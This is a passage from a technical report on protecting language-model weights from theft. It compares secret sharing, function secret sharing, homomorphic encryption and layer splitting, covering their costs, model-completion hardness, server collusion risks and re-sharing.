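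With 64-bit numbers, that table would have 2^64 entries. FSS compresses each server's share of it into a short key made up of a random seed and one correction per bit, so the key grows with the number of bits instead of the number of possible values. For each bit of the opened number, the server expands its seed into two new seeds, keeps the left one for a 0 or the right one for a 1, and applies the correction. The dealer picks the corrections so that both servers hold the same seed once a bit of the opened number differs from the matching bit of the range's boundary. The values they have accumulated by then add up to 1 on one side of the boundary and 0 on the other.

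The FSS keys still take up a lot of space in total. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* reports more than 10 megabytes of keys per server for a small model with 12,624 comparisons, or roughly 800 bytes per comparison. Like triples, the keys can be used only once. FSS gives a slightly weaker guarantee than additive shares, because its keys are secure only if an attacker cannot break the pseudorandom generator they rely on. Garbled circuits rely on a similar assumption.

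Until recently, developers wrote a separate FSS protocol for each function. *FuseFSS* replaces these protocols with one pattern. It divides each function into intervals and approximates each piece with a simple polynomial. One FSS evaluation handles the comparisons, and a second returns shares of the coefficients for the interval that x falls into, without revealing that interval. The servers then compute the polynomial with triples. The number of intervals after masking can depend on the mask, so the dealer pads every key to a fixed size to prevent the key's size from leaking information about the mask. In a test on GELU, this padding made the step almost four times slower.

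### Polynomials and lost accuracy

If one polynomial covers the whole range of inputs, the servers can skip the comparisons and use triples alone. But it is hard to keep the inputs in range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates e^x near zero, but at x = −1 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.37, and at x = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.02. A polynomial of higher degree stays accurate over a wider range but takes more multiplications.

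Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a bound under which the required polynomial degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. In language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and these outliers widen the range for all of them. As one remedy, the owner can multiply the weight matrices beforehand by rotations that spread an outlier over many coordinates and leave the model's output unchanged. Fan and colleagues then measure the ranges on ordinary text. They add safety margins and checks because these measurements don't guarantee that every prompt will stay within the ranges.

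The approximations can be very accurate. Fan and colleagues build on an earlier group's finding that errors of up to 2^−12 in these functions did not make a Llama model measurably worse at predicting text. In 13 tests of BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary model's accuracy, and was usually much closer. Still, Wang, Liu and colleagues observed in *SIGuard* that secure inference often shifts a model's predictions slightly, largely because it approximates functions such as softmax.

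Other systems change the model to suit the protocol. According to *SharedRequest* (2026), MPCFormer approximates the functions that run slowly under the protocol, then uses distillation to train the altered model to imitate the original. SecFormer builds on this with redesigned versions of softmax, GELU and normalisation. The owner has to retrain, and gets a different model from the one they set out to protect. Most systems change the computation to some degree. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems and classed 40 as approximate, 14 as running a modified model and only 7 as exact.

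### Memory

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. As 64-bit additive shares, it takes up 560 gigabytes on every server. In replicated sharing with three servers, each server holds two shares, so each needs 1,120 gigabytes and the three together need 3,360. The ordinary model would fit on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. One server in the replicated scheme would need 14 of these GPUs to hold its shares, with no room left for activations.

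Two servers that use triples with a permanent mask on the weights end up with the same 1,120 gigabytes each, because each keeps its share of the mask A as well as the public masked weights E. (It no longer needs its share of W, which it can compute from the other two.)

Developers often shrink ordinary models by quantisation, which rounds the weights to 8 or even 4 bits. Shares don't shrink with them, because a share is a random number that can take any value up to the modulus, and the modulus has to leave room for products. Ugurbil and colleagues calculate that multiplying 8-bit numbers needs 16 bits and that a common truncation method adds about 40 bits of random padding, so the servers work with 56-bit numbers. Their own method replaces the padding with a comparison. With an 8-bit modulus it uses 83 percent less memory and 61 percent less communication than the older method, but with a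 modulus above 27 bits it sends more data.

### Preparation, and the work during the query

The dealer can make its triples and FSS keys before a query arrives, because they don't depend on the prompt. Many published timings therefore count only the online phase, which starts when the query arrives. This is reasonable for a service that answers a few questions a day. A busy service uses up triples and keys as fast as the dealer supplies them, so its speed depends on whichever is slower, the dealer's preparation or the online phase.

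Preparation can easily take longer than running the model. SIGMA, a 2024 system based on function secret sharing, ran a model with 13 billion weights in 38 seconds, but needed 419 gigabytes of keys for that one pass. Sending those keys over a connection of 9.4 gigabits per second would take about six minutes. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems and found that the published figures covered the whole computation, including preparation, for 42 of them, only the online phase for 11, and something narrower for 9.

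*FuseFSS* estimates the duration of the online phase by adding the time spent computing on the shares, transferring data, and waiting for messages. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, the estimate is 9.94 seconds, assuming a wide-area connection of 400 megabytes per second with a round trip of 4 milliseconds. Computation takes 1.0 second, and transferring 0.89 gigabytes in each direction takes 4.5 seconds. The remaining 4.5 seconds correspond to about 1,100 rounds at 4 milliseconds each.

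Faster GPUs would shorten only the computation, and a faster connection would shorten only the data transfer. The time spent waiting for messages to travel between the servers depends on distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds limits the servers to a few hundred kilometres apart. With servers on different continents and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, a model with 110 million weights would spend about 90 seconds on waiting alone. This is awkward for an owner trying to protect weights, who may want the servers in separate buildings or countries as well as under separate control.

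### Measured results

The largest published runs are hard to compare. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one that was directly comparable. The table gives the time to generate one token where available. A pass means processing the whole input once, which produces one new token.

| System | Model | Parties | Setting | Time | Data exchanged | Preparation |
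|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | 3 servers | 20 Gbit/s local network | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB | Included |
| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2 servers and dealer | GPUs | 38 s per pass | 19 GB | 419 GB of keys, not in the time |
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B | User and provider | CPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB | Included |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens | 2 servers and dealer | GPUs | 8.9 s per pass | Not reported | 134 GB of keys, made in 5.1 s |
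| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | 2 servers and dealer | GPUs | 10.6 s per pass | Not reported | 160 GB of keys, made in 6.6 s |
| Packed secret sharing (2026) | VGG16, an image model | Up to 63 servers | Local and wide-area networks | Up to 1.75 times faster than its predecessor | Up to 6.8 times less | Included |

All of these systems assume semi-honest servers, as do 55 of the 62 in the audit. Only four protect against malicious ones.

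PUMA was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports its speed as five minutes per token, a figure that is often quoted. The 164 seconds in the table is the extra time for a second token, so it excludes the time spent processing the prompt.

When FuseFSS's developers ran SIGMA on their own machines, it took 10.9 seconds for LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, which makes FuseFSS 1.22 times faster. Its apparent fourfold advantage over SIGMA comes mostly from a smaller model, a different input and newer hardware. On BERT and GPT models, FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA, with keys 20 to 24 percent smaller. Its developers also tried to test SHAFT, a 2025 system whose softmax takes a fixed number of rounds, but couldn't get SHAFT's GPT-2 version to run on their GPUs.

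The model generates an answer one token at a time, so dividing the 8.9 seconds by 64 would not give the time per token of an answer. With an input of 16 tokens, a quarter as long, FuseFSS still needed 5.6 seconds and 69 gigabytes of keys.

Packed secret sharing aims to reduce the overhead of adding servers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues hide several secrets in one of Shamir's polynomials, so that one operation on the shares handles all of them. Each additional secret lowers by one the number of colluding servers the scheme can tolerate. With 63 servers, an ordinary Shamir scheme tolerates 31 colluding servers, and packing eight secrets together reduces this to 24. In their 63-server test, the previous system ran out of memory. They tested only image-recognition networks, so the method's performance on a language model is unknown.

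Several of these figures are of little use to someone who wants to hide weights from the servers. FuseFSS treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. BumbleBee runs between a user and a model provider who has the weights in readable form, so it hides them only from the user. Das and colleagues count 49 systems that protect both input and model, but 43 of the 62 involve just two parties or a client and a server, and in most such designs one of the two is the provider. PUMA's three-server design is the more relevant precedent for an owner who distrusts the host.

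Hiding the weights need not add much traffic, though. With a permanent mask on LLaMA-7B's weights, the servers open about 23,000 masked activations per layer for each token. Over 32 layers that is 6 megabytes per server, compared with the 2.1 gigabytes that PUMA exchanges. Most of the communication comes from the non-linear functions, which have to run on shares anyway because readable activations would reveal the weights. Keeping the weights secret mainly requires more memory and larger matrix products.

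### The gap to ordinary serving

SIGMA still holds the record for a conventional protocol, with a model of 13 billion weights. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, with no increase since. Two later systems ran larger models, but only about 2.8 billion of the 16.4 billion weights in CryptoMoE's model are active for any one token, and FLUTE encrypted only part of its 70-billion-weight model. The largest public models have more than a trillion weights. Most evaluations use much smaller models than these systems did, and *From Models to Services* notes that they stop at the scale of BERT.

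Das and colleagues estimated what larger models would require by fitting a curve to each system's published results and extending it. For a model with 70 billion weights, they project that SIGMA would take 115 seconds per pass and need 1.4 terabytes of keys, while PUMA would take 27 minutes per token and BumbleBee 2.3 hours. An ordinary GPU server takes tens of milliseconds, so these systems would be three to five orders of magnitude slower. A 500-token answer would take SIGMA about 16 hours and PUMA more than nine days.

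These projections extend to models more than five times as large as the largest one measured. A fit to SIGMA's times for the smaller models gave the 13-billion-parameter model's time to within 8 percent. PUMA and BumbleBee have results at only one large size, so their projections rest on assumptions about how resource use grows with model size. They are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is all Das and colleagues claim.

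Better hardware alone won't make MPC as fast as an ordinary server. With a model of this size, the three systems would exchange between 18 and 58 gigabytes per token. Sending that much over a dedicated 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take between 1.4 and 4.6 seconds, dozens of times longer than an ordinary server needs to produce the whole token. A usable service for a large model would need protocols that send far less data. For now, MPC is realistic only for small models or for a few queries that aren't urgent.

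### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption avoids the exchange between servers. The user encrypts the prompt, a single server computes on the encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the answer. In *SoK*, a review of this approach, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 frameworks that have run language models of up to 8 billion weights. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on a single GPU. A comparable earlier design took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware.

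These systems protect the user's data but explicitly don't protect the owner's weights, which the server holds in readable form. Many designs work this way because multiplying an encrypted number by a readable weight is much easier than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

The owner could encrypt the weights as well, but somebody must then hold the key that decrypts the answers. If the weights are encrypted under the same key, whoever holds it can also decrypt them. Splitting the key among several parties would prevent any one of them from doing this alone, but the owner would again have to trust that not enough of them collude to decrypt the weights.

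Hybrid systems such as BumbleBee use homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the non-linear functions. They do this because pure MPC needs such frequent interaction that latency and bandwidth can become the bottleneck, according to *EncFormer* (2026). In the usual hybrid, the provider multiplies its own readable weights by the user's encrypted activations, so the hybrid has the same limitation as Fan and colleagues' design.

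### Training on shares

Much less is known about training on shares, and none of the language-model results above involved it. SecureML trained small models using two servers in 2017, and Orca, a 2024 system that *FuseFSS* cites, uses FSS on GPUs for both training and inference.

Training should take considerably more computation and communication per token than running the model. The servers have to work backwards through the model to find out how to change each weight, which takes roughly twice as many multiplications as computing the output. The weights also change at each of the many thousands of training steps, so the servers can't keep using a permanent mask. They need a fresh one every step, and for 7 billion weights each server would have to send 56 gigabytes per step just to open the masked weights.

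For now, an owner would therefore train the model in the ordinary way and split the weights afterwards. A readable copy of the weights exists at the training site throughout training, and the owner has to protect it by other means.

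## Giving each server some of the layers instead

Giving each server some of the layers in ordinary, readable form takes much less computation and communication than secret sharing. Alder might run the first 16 layers of LLaMA-7B and send the resulting activations to Birch, which runs the other 16. Developers already spread large models over many processors this way because the models don't fit on one. The servers need no triples, approximated functions or extra memory. For each token, Alder sends Birch 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, whereas PUMA's servers exchange 2.1 gigabytes. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, cite a speed of 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight model on Petals, which splits models across computers this way.

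People often confuse this method with secret sharing, partly because some developers use the same name for both. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, call their system secure multiparty computation, although its servers hold whole layers. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the client kept the embedding table and the first and last layers. The rest was split into two halves, and three servers held copies of each half so that the client could compare their results. Each server could read its own 3.3 billion weights, about 41 percent of the model. Two dishonest servers, one from each group, could put together everything except the client's layers, even if the other four were honest. Yet the paper claims that the weights are secure as long as one server is honest.

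The servers can also read the activations, which reveal much of the prompt. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) reports that even a simple linear model recovered the input text notably well from the sixth layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating the last layer's activations as being as sensitive as the text.

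### Consent to every pass

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, a 2018 paper from the AI company DeepMind, Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed splitting a model by layer so that several parties could share control of it. The parties would train the model together, and each would have to consent to every forward pass (running the model) and every backward pass (working out how to change the weights). They ruled out MPC and homomorphic encryption for training large networks, citing overheads per multiplication of more than 24 times for MPC and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption.

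In their scheme, Alder holds the first layer and Birch the rest. For each training step, Alder runs its layer and sends Birch the activations. Birch completes the forward pass, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards to its first layer. It then sends Alder the gradients, which indicate how the activations should have differed, and Alder uses them to update its layer.

Neither party can run the model alone unless it can replace the layers it lacks. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They ask how much training an attacker needs to recover a trained model's original performance, given some of its weights and all of its training data. For an agent that learns by trial and error, the attacker gets a simulator of the environment instead of the data.

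They measure hardness as the cost of retraining divided by the cost of the original training. If the original training took 100,000 steps to reach a certain performance and the attacker needs 40,000, the ratio is 0.4. Formally,

hardness(α) = inf over T′ of E[C′(T′, ℓα) / C(T, ℓα)].

Here C is the number of steps the original procedure T took to bring the loss (a measure of error) down to ℓα, and C′ is the number a retraining procedure T′ needs to reach the same loss. E is the average over random events in training, and "inf" means that the fastest available procedure counts. The hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always train a new model from scratch.

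The parameter α allows for an attacker who would accept a slightly worse model. The target ranges from the performance of an untrained model at α = 0 to the original's best performance at α = 1. For example, if an untrained network gets every image wrong and the trained one gets 25 percent wrong, α = 0.9 sets the target at a 32.5 percent error rate.

### What the experiments found

Martic and colleagues trained several networks, then replaced one layer at a time with random weights. They retrained either the whole network or only the new layer, with the other weights frozen. On two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, only retraining the whole network restored full performance. This took 39 to 44 percent of the original training for AlexNet and 34 to 36 percent for ResNet50, depending on which layer was replaced.

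Making a slightly worse copy of ResNet50 (α = 0.9) took only 2 to 15 percent of the training originally needed to reach that level. For comparison, 40 percent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4 would be about $31 million, a cost that would stop most criminals but not a state.

The location of the missing layer mattered most for A3C, an agent that learned to play Atari games. The table gives the lower of the two retraining methods' medians at α = 1, averaged over 44 games.

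| Missing layer | Weights in the layer | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 8,192 | 0.66 |
| Second convolutional layer | 32,768 | 0.47 |
| Third convolutional layer | 36,864 | 0.39 |
| Fully connected layer | 1,179,648 | 0.33 |
| Policy output | 9,216 | 0.29 |
| Value output | 512 | 0.11 |

The first layer has less than 1 percent of the weights but was twice as hard to replace as the fully connected layer, which has 93 percent. Martic and colleagues suggest that a new first layer makes all later activations wrong, which may mislead the training of the layers above it. They also compared a small and a large AlexNet, with 7 million and 55 million weights, and found no significant difference in hardness. So an owner can't judge a split by how many weights each party holds.

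Agents were generally harder to complete than image networks, because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to gather useful experience again. Rainbow, another Atari agent, stores its recent experience in a replay buffer. Replacing one of its layers took 70 to 71 percent of the original training when the attacker started with an empty buffer, but 39 to 52 percent when the attacker had the trained agent's buffer. Replacing a layer of IMPALA, which learned 28 tasks in the three-dimensional environment DeepMind Lab, took 39 to 51 percent.

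### Why these figures are only upper bounds

Martic and colleagues stress that their results are upper bounds on the hardness, since much faster retraining procedures probably exist. For example, the value output in the table has a measured hardness of 0.11, but a thief who lacks only this part could in principle use the agent immediately, because A3C uses the value output during training and doesn't need it to choose moves.

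The figures for image networks also seem to depend on the retraining schedule. Training usually starts with large changes to the weights and later switches to smaller ones, and this switch often improves accuracy abruptly. When retraining ResNet50, Martic and colleagues made the switch after 20,000 steps. The original training ran for 60,000 steps, so a hardness of about 0.35 suggests that the network recovered soon after the switch, whichever layer was missing. An attacker might have needed fewer steps by switching sooner.

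A party that helps run the model may not need to retrain at all. Birch receives the outputs of Alder's layer, and if it also knows the inputs, it can solve for the weights with the same algebra that makes readable activations unsafe under MPC. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer has 364 numbers, and a single image gives about 3,000 equations for them if Alder sends the filter's direct outputs, so a few images should be enough. Martic and colleagues mention access to activations as something to investigate further, but their experiments don't include it.

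There has been little follow-up. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is relatively little prior work on splitting models for shared governance, and calls for more proofs of concept and tests of how well they work.

### Starting from a public model

In 2018, the attacker had to start the missing layer from random weights. Today many developers start with an openly available model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same model and use its layers in place of the missing ones.

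Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this on a related kind of split. Running a whole network in the enclave of an ordinary device can be up to 50 times slower than on its GPU, so several designs keep only the supposedly sensitive parts in the enclave and leave the rest readable. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
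2. They copy all the readable weights into it and keep the public weights for the hidden parts.
3. They send the protected model a limited number of queries, fewer than 1 percent of the number of training examples.
4. They train the copy on the answers.

An extended version, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), attacked five designs using five image-recognition networks and four datasets. It compared the accuracy of each stolen copy with the accuracy the attacker achieves if the enclave hides the whole network.

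| What the enclave hides | Average accuracy of the copy, relative to hiding everything |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| The largest 1 percent of weights | 3.85 |
| The first four layers | 4.10 |
| A random 20 percent of layers | 4.20 |
| The last layer | 4.27 |
| Non-linear functions, with the other layers scrambled | 4.56 |
| Nothing | 4.57 |

Most of these designs therefore offered almost no protection. For example, one network classified 82 percent of images correctly in a test with 100 categories. The stolen copy reached 78 percent even with the network's first four layers hidden, but would have reached 15 percent if the attacker had seen only the answers. The scrambling failed because the attacker could use the public model to work out how the owner had rearranged the weights, and recovered 95 percent of the weights.

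Hiding more layers helps, but no single proportion is safe for every model. Zhang, Gong and colleagues hid AlexNet's layers starting from the output. On two of the four datasets, hiding 39 percent of the computation protected the model as well as hiding everything, while on the other two they had to hide all of it.

Both groups attribute the problem to fine-tuning the whole model before splitting it, because the private training then changes the readable layers too. Their system, TEESlice, keeps a public model unchanged outside the enclave and trains small additional parts that stay inside. Copies stolen from TEESlice were on average 1.32 times as accurate as copies stolen when the whole model was hidden. This approach protects what the owner added to a public model, but it doesn't help an owner who trained the entire model privately, because such a model has no public part to leave outside.

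These attacks matter most for fine-tuned models. If a model was trained from scratch with an unpublished architecture, the attacker may not find a public model whose layers fit. The model's protection then depends on how hard it is to retrain the missing layers, and nobody has a lower bound on that difficulty.

### Layers that change over time

Long and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, address a different weakness of splitting by layer. They consider a network of volunteers who train and run a model together, each holding a stage of consecutive layers. An attacker could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

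To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose a number passes through a weight of 2 at Alder and then a weight of 3 at Birch, so the two together multiply it by 6. If Alder multiplies its weight by 5 and Birch divides its own by 5, they hold 10 and 0.6, and the product is still 6. If they later repeat this with a factor of 4, they hold 40 and 0.15. An attacker who copied Alder's 10 before the second change and Birch's 0.15 after it gets 1.5 instead of 6. In a real model, the factor is a random invertible matrix with millions of entries, and the servers delete it after use.

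Making a change every 30 seconds adds about 3 percent to the response time. In tests on two small language models, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the output.

The attacker now has to collect all the stages within three consecutive periods. Long and colleagues derive the chance of this for a given set of three periods as

[1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S,

where p is the fraction of machines the attacker controls, S is the number of stages, and R is the number of copies of each stage. With 20 stages, three copies of each and 1 percent of the machines, the attacker's chance over a whole year is less than one in a trillion. With 10 percent of the machines, they could expect to succeed within about a week, and with 1 percent of the machines but 100 copies of each stage, within minutes. The formula assumes that the network reassigns machines at random in every period, so letting them keep their stages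 for longer would slow the attacker down. Still, an honest majority is far from enough.

This calculation covers only the chance of collecting a complete, matching set of stages. It doesn't show that a single stage is secret, and each participant can still read the stage it holds. The evidence that mismatched stages are of little use is experimental. Long and colleagues joined mismatched layers of a model with 1 billion weights and retrained it, which took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch. A better method could need less, so this result is an upper bound, like the hardness measured by Martic and colleagues.

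Long and colleagues describe one such method themselves. If the same input passes through the network before and after a change, an attacker who sees the activations both times can solve for the matrix that connects them, which would reduce the work required almost to zero. They consider it impractical to force identical inputs and think the attack is easy to defend against, but they tested the system only in simulations on a single machine.

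### A layer reveals itself

*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) combines both kinds of splitting. A gateway server holds the first few layers, and remote servers hold secret shares of the weights in the remaining linear layers. A thief who copies the gateway's memory can study those first layers, fine-tune them or build them into another model, whereas copying the shares on one remote server yields only random numbers.

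The difference between dividing a model by layer and secret-sharing its weights grows as a thief breaks into more servers. Suppose an owner puts each layer of a 32-layer model on its own server. A thief who breaks into 31 of the servers has about 97 percent of the layers' weights and only has to replace the missing layer. If the owner instead splits every weight into 32 additive shares, one per server, a thief with 31 shares of each weight knows no more about the weights than a thief with none.

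## What it takes for servers not to collude

With secret sharing, colluding servers learn either all of the weights or nothing about them, depending on which shares they hold. With additive shares, Alder and Birch can together read the model if they are the only two servers, but they learn nothing if Cedar holds a third share. With replicated sharing among three servers, any two can rebuild the weights, so three different pairs could collude, compared with one pair in the two-server setup. Adding a third server in this way makes theft somewhat easier, because an attacker can choose the two least secure servers.

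Even a single server can see the model's architecture and the length and arrival time of each prompt. A coalition above the threshold can read the weights, and it can also read the prompts if its members kept their shares of the activations.

### Why collusion leaves no trace

A server can collude without breaking the protocol. Birch can run the model correctly, send every message on time and separately give Alder a copy of its disk. Users get the same answers as before, and checks for wrong numbers don't detect the collusion because all the numbers are right.

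Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, point out that whoever shared the secret can't detect collusion between the servers, let alone prove it to a judge, without access to the channel they used. The colluders can even hide their shares from each other by running a second MPC protocol that takes the shares as inputs and outputs the secret, or whatever part of it they want. Neither has the other's share, so neither can produce it as evidence.

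For its higher security levels, RAND recommends limiting how much data can leave the building, but this works poorly for servers that compute together. A complete set of 64-bit shares of LLaMA-7B takes up 56 gigabytes. PUMA's servers exchange 2.1 gigabytes per token, so they normally send that much in about 27 tokens. If a server added 1 percent to this traffic and hid its shares there, it could pass on all of them within about 2,700 tokens, or a few long answers. The shares look as random as the ordinary messages, so inspecting the traffic wouldn't reveal them.

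*More is Merrier* (2022), a paper on private database queries, says it is fair to describe all of MPC as relying on the assumption that servers don't collude. The model's owner has to judge the server operators before handing out any shares, because collusion may leave nothing to observe until a copy of the model turns up, and by then the owner can't take it back.

### Pacts and common failures

To collude deliberately, two operators must both want the weights and trust each other enough to say so. But a shared weakness that gives one attacker access to both servers can expose the weights without any agreement between the operators.

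The most obvious common cause is a shared cloud provider. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, note that some companies treat physically separate servers as sufficient even if one administrator controls them all. They reject this because one malicious employee at the data centre could read both servers' memories. They add that if everybody trusts the provider anyway, it could do the whole computation itself without cryptography.

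Other common causes are easier to overlook. If Alder and Birch run the same MPC program, one flaw or malicious update exposes both. They may also share a maintenance contractor, a staff login service or a processor manufacturer. A court may have authority over both operators, or one company may buy the other. The blog post *evaluating mpc* states the underlying assumption that breaking into more parties should take more effort, which is doubtful if they are all deployed in the same environment.

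Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance per year of breaking into each server, and the break-ins are independent. The chance of getting into both Alder and Birch in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. Now suppose there is also a 0.5 percent chance per year of a failure that opens every server at once. The total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0051,

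or about 0.51 percent, which is 51 times higher.

| Design | Servers needed to rebuild the weights | Yearly risk if independent | Yearly risk with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, additive shares | Both | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three servers, replicated shares | Any two | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| Three servers, additive shares | All three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

Without the common cause, the third design would be 300 times safer than the second, but the common cause removes almost all of the difference. A single server with a readable copy would have a 1 percent risk of theft without the common cause and about 1.5 percent with it. In this example, splitting the model between two servers therefore makes theft about three times less likely instead of 100 times. Making each server ten times harder to break into would lower the two-server risk only from 0.51 to 0.50 percent, while halving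 the probability of the common cause would nearly halve it.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real operators, and the probability of a common cause is the hardest to estimate because it includes undiscovered flaws. The calculation is still useful for deciding what to spend money on. Once two servers are reasonably secure, moving one to a different cloud or running independently written software on it adds more security than adding a third server that resembles the first two.

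Separation also creates new weak points. In 2020, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) and several partners built a system for COVID-19 statistics with one server on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, reports that a program on Amazon's side had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's. Each exchange crossed a real security boundary, but the engineers could also misconfigure any of the accounts and roles involved, leaving a hole that could undermine the cryptography.

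### Fast protocols bring the servers together

Birch is safest far from Alder, under different management and a different government, but the two servers work fastest when they are next door to each other. In the earlier estimate for BERT-base, about 1,100 rounds at 4 milliseconds each added 4.5 seconds of waiting. With 200 metres of fibre between the servers, a signal would take about 2 microseconds to make the round trip, and all 1,100 rounds would need a few milliseconds of travel time.

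Liu and colleagues tested how much MPC could gain from such short distances. They connected two servers directly and multiplied a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix by a vector, assuming semi-honest servers. Replacing a 10-gigabit network card with a 200-gigabit one made little difference to garbled circuits, because the processor was the bottleneck. They then used remote direct memory access, which moves data between two machines' memories without going through the operating system, and rewrote parts of the software to suit it. This made garbled circuits about 4.5 times faster and secret sharing about 10 times faster.

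They estimate that moving from a long-distance network to a fast local one could make MPC up to 1,000 times faster. Their own tests account for only part of this. Another factor of 10 comes from earlier work, and the last factor of 10 would come from using more processor cores and network cards, which they haven't tried. They call the estimate optimistic. Direct memory access also opens part of each machine's memory to the other, which gives an intruder in one machine another way to attack the other.

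To keep nearby servers independent, Liu and colleagues propose that large operators build small data centres in separate buildings on the same city block, each with its own staff and guards. A 150-metre cable carrying 200 gigabits per second costs only about $500, so the operators could link their servers in pairs. Smaller organisations could rent this service, but Liu and colleagues knew of nobody offering it.

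People can already rent colocation space, where they put their own servers in someone else's building. The landlord doesn't control the software but has physical access to both machines and could attach a device to read their memory. Liu and colleagues suggest posting a trusted guard or using cages that wipe or destroy a server when someone opens them, though they leave the cages to future research.

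These arrangements suit two hospitals that want to combine their records better than they suit a model owner worried about a government. Both buildings are normally under the same government, which could send officers to both at the same time. Liu and colleagues mention placing the buildings on either side of a national border, but there can't be many suitable borders. For weights that a government might want, the owner probably has to put the servers far apart and accept slower service.

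### The owner's copy and the dealer's masks

Independent servers don't protect the readable weights from which the owner made the shares. The owner may well keep a copy, and a thief could steal it without attacking the servers. Deleting it would remove this risk, but nobody else can verify the deletion, and a failed disk at Alder could then make the model unrecoverable. Keeping a copy offline is a reasonable compromise, as long as the owner counts it as another place from which the model can leak.

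The random numbers used to make the shares need the same care. Suppose the owner generates Alder's shares from a short random seed, and the seed ends up in a log file. Anyone who reads the log can recreate all of Alder's shares, and then needs only Birch's shares to recover the weights.

The dealer, which prepares the multiplication triples, is a more serious problem because it stays involved. In the earlier example, the weight was 7, the dealer chose 11 as the mask *a*, and the servers opened the masked weight *e*, which was 252. If Birch gives the dealer its record of *e*, the dealer can recover the weight without anything from Alder by adding 11 and 252 to get 263, which is 7 modulo 256.

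Function secret sharing has the same weakness. The dealer and one server can together unmask the activations and, with enough activations, solve for the weights. A design with two servers and a dealer therefore has three pairs that could collude to recover the weights, just like three servers with replicated shares. People who call it a two-server system tend to leave out the two pairs that include the dealer.

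With ordinary triples, the dealer can delete its random numbers once it has delivered them. But if the weights have a permanent mask, the dealer must keep that mask to prepare material for every new query, which gives attackers a reason to break into even an honest dealer.

The owner could be the dealer, since it already knows the weights. But with FuseFSS, it would have to produce and send 134 gigabytes of keys for every pass of LLaMA-7B. The users would also have to trust the owner not to work with a server to read their prompts. Servers can instead make triples among themselves with oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption, though this makes preparation slower. Replicated sharing doesn't need a dealer.

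Some party also has to reconstruct the answer from the servers' shares. In *PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021), several model owners, such as hospitals, secret-share their models among servers that combine the models' predictions. A separate aggregator reconstructs the results and adds noise before passing them on, which makes it harder for users to find out whose records were in the training data. Jarin and Eshete assume that the servers don't collude and that the aggregator neither discloses the true results nor uses them to copy the models. The aggregator never holds a share of the weights, but it sees more accurate results than any user does because it sees them before the noise is added.

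### Replacing the shares

An attacker doesn't have to break into both servers at the same time. If the shares stay the same for years, an attacker can combine a copy of Alder's from the first year with a copy of Birch's from the fifth. If each server has the made-up 1 percent risk per year and the break-ins have no common cause, the chance that an attacker gets into each server at least once in ten years is about 0.91 percent.

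Re-sharing, which Shamir suggested for his polynomials, also makes old copies of additive shares useless. Suppose Alder holds 200 and Birch holds 63, which together give the weight 7. Alder picks a random number, say 50, and sends it to Birch. Alder adds 50 to its share to get 250, and Birch subtracts 50 to get 13. The new shares still give 7, and nobody had to rebuild the weight to make them. A thief who combines Alder's old 200 with Birch's new 13 gets 213 and learns nothing about the weight.

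If the servers change their shares every year, and each break-in yields only that year's shares, the ten-year risk falls from 0.91 to 0.10 percent. Changing them every month lowers it to about 0.008 percent. The risk from the common cause, at 0.5 percent per year, still adds up to about 4.9 percent over ten years, however often the servers change their shares.

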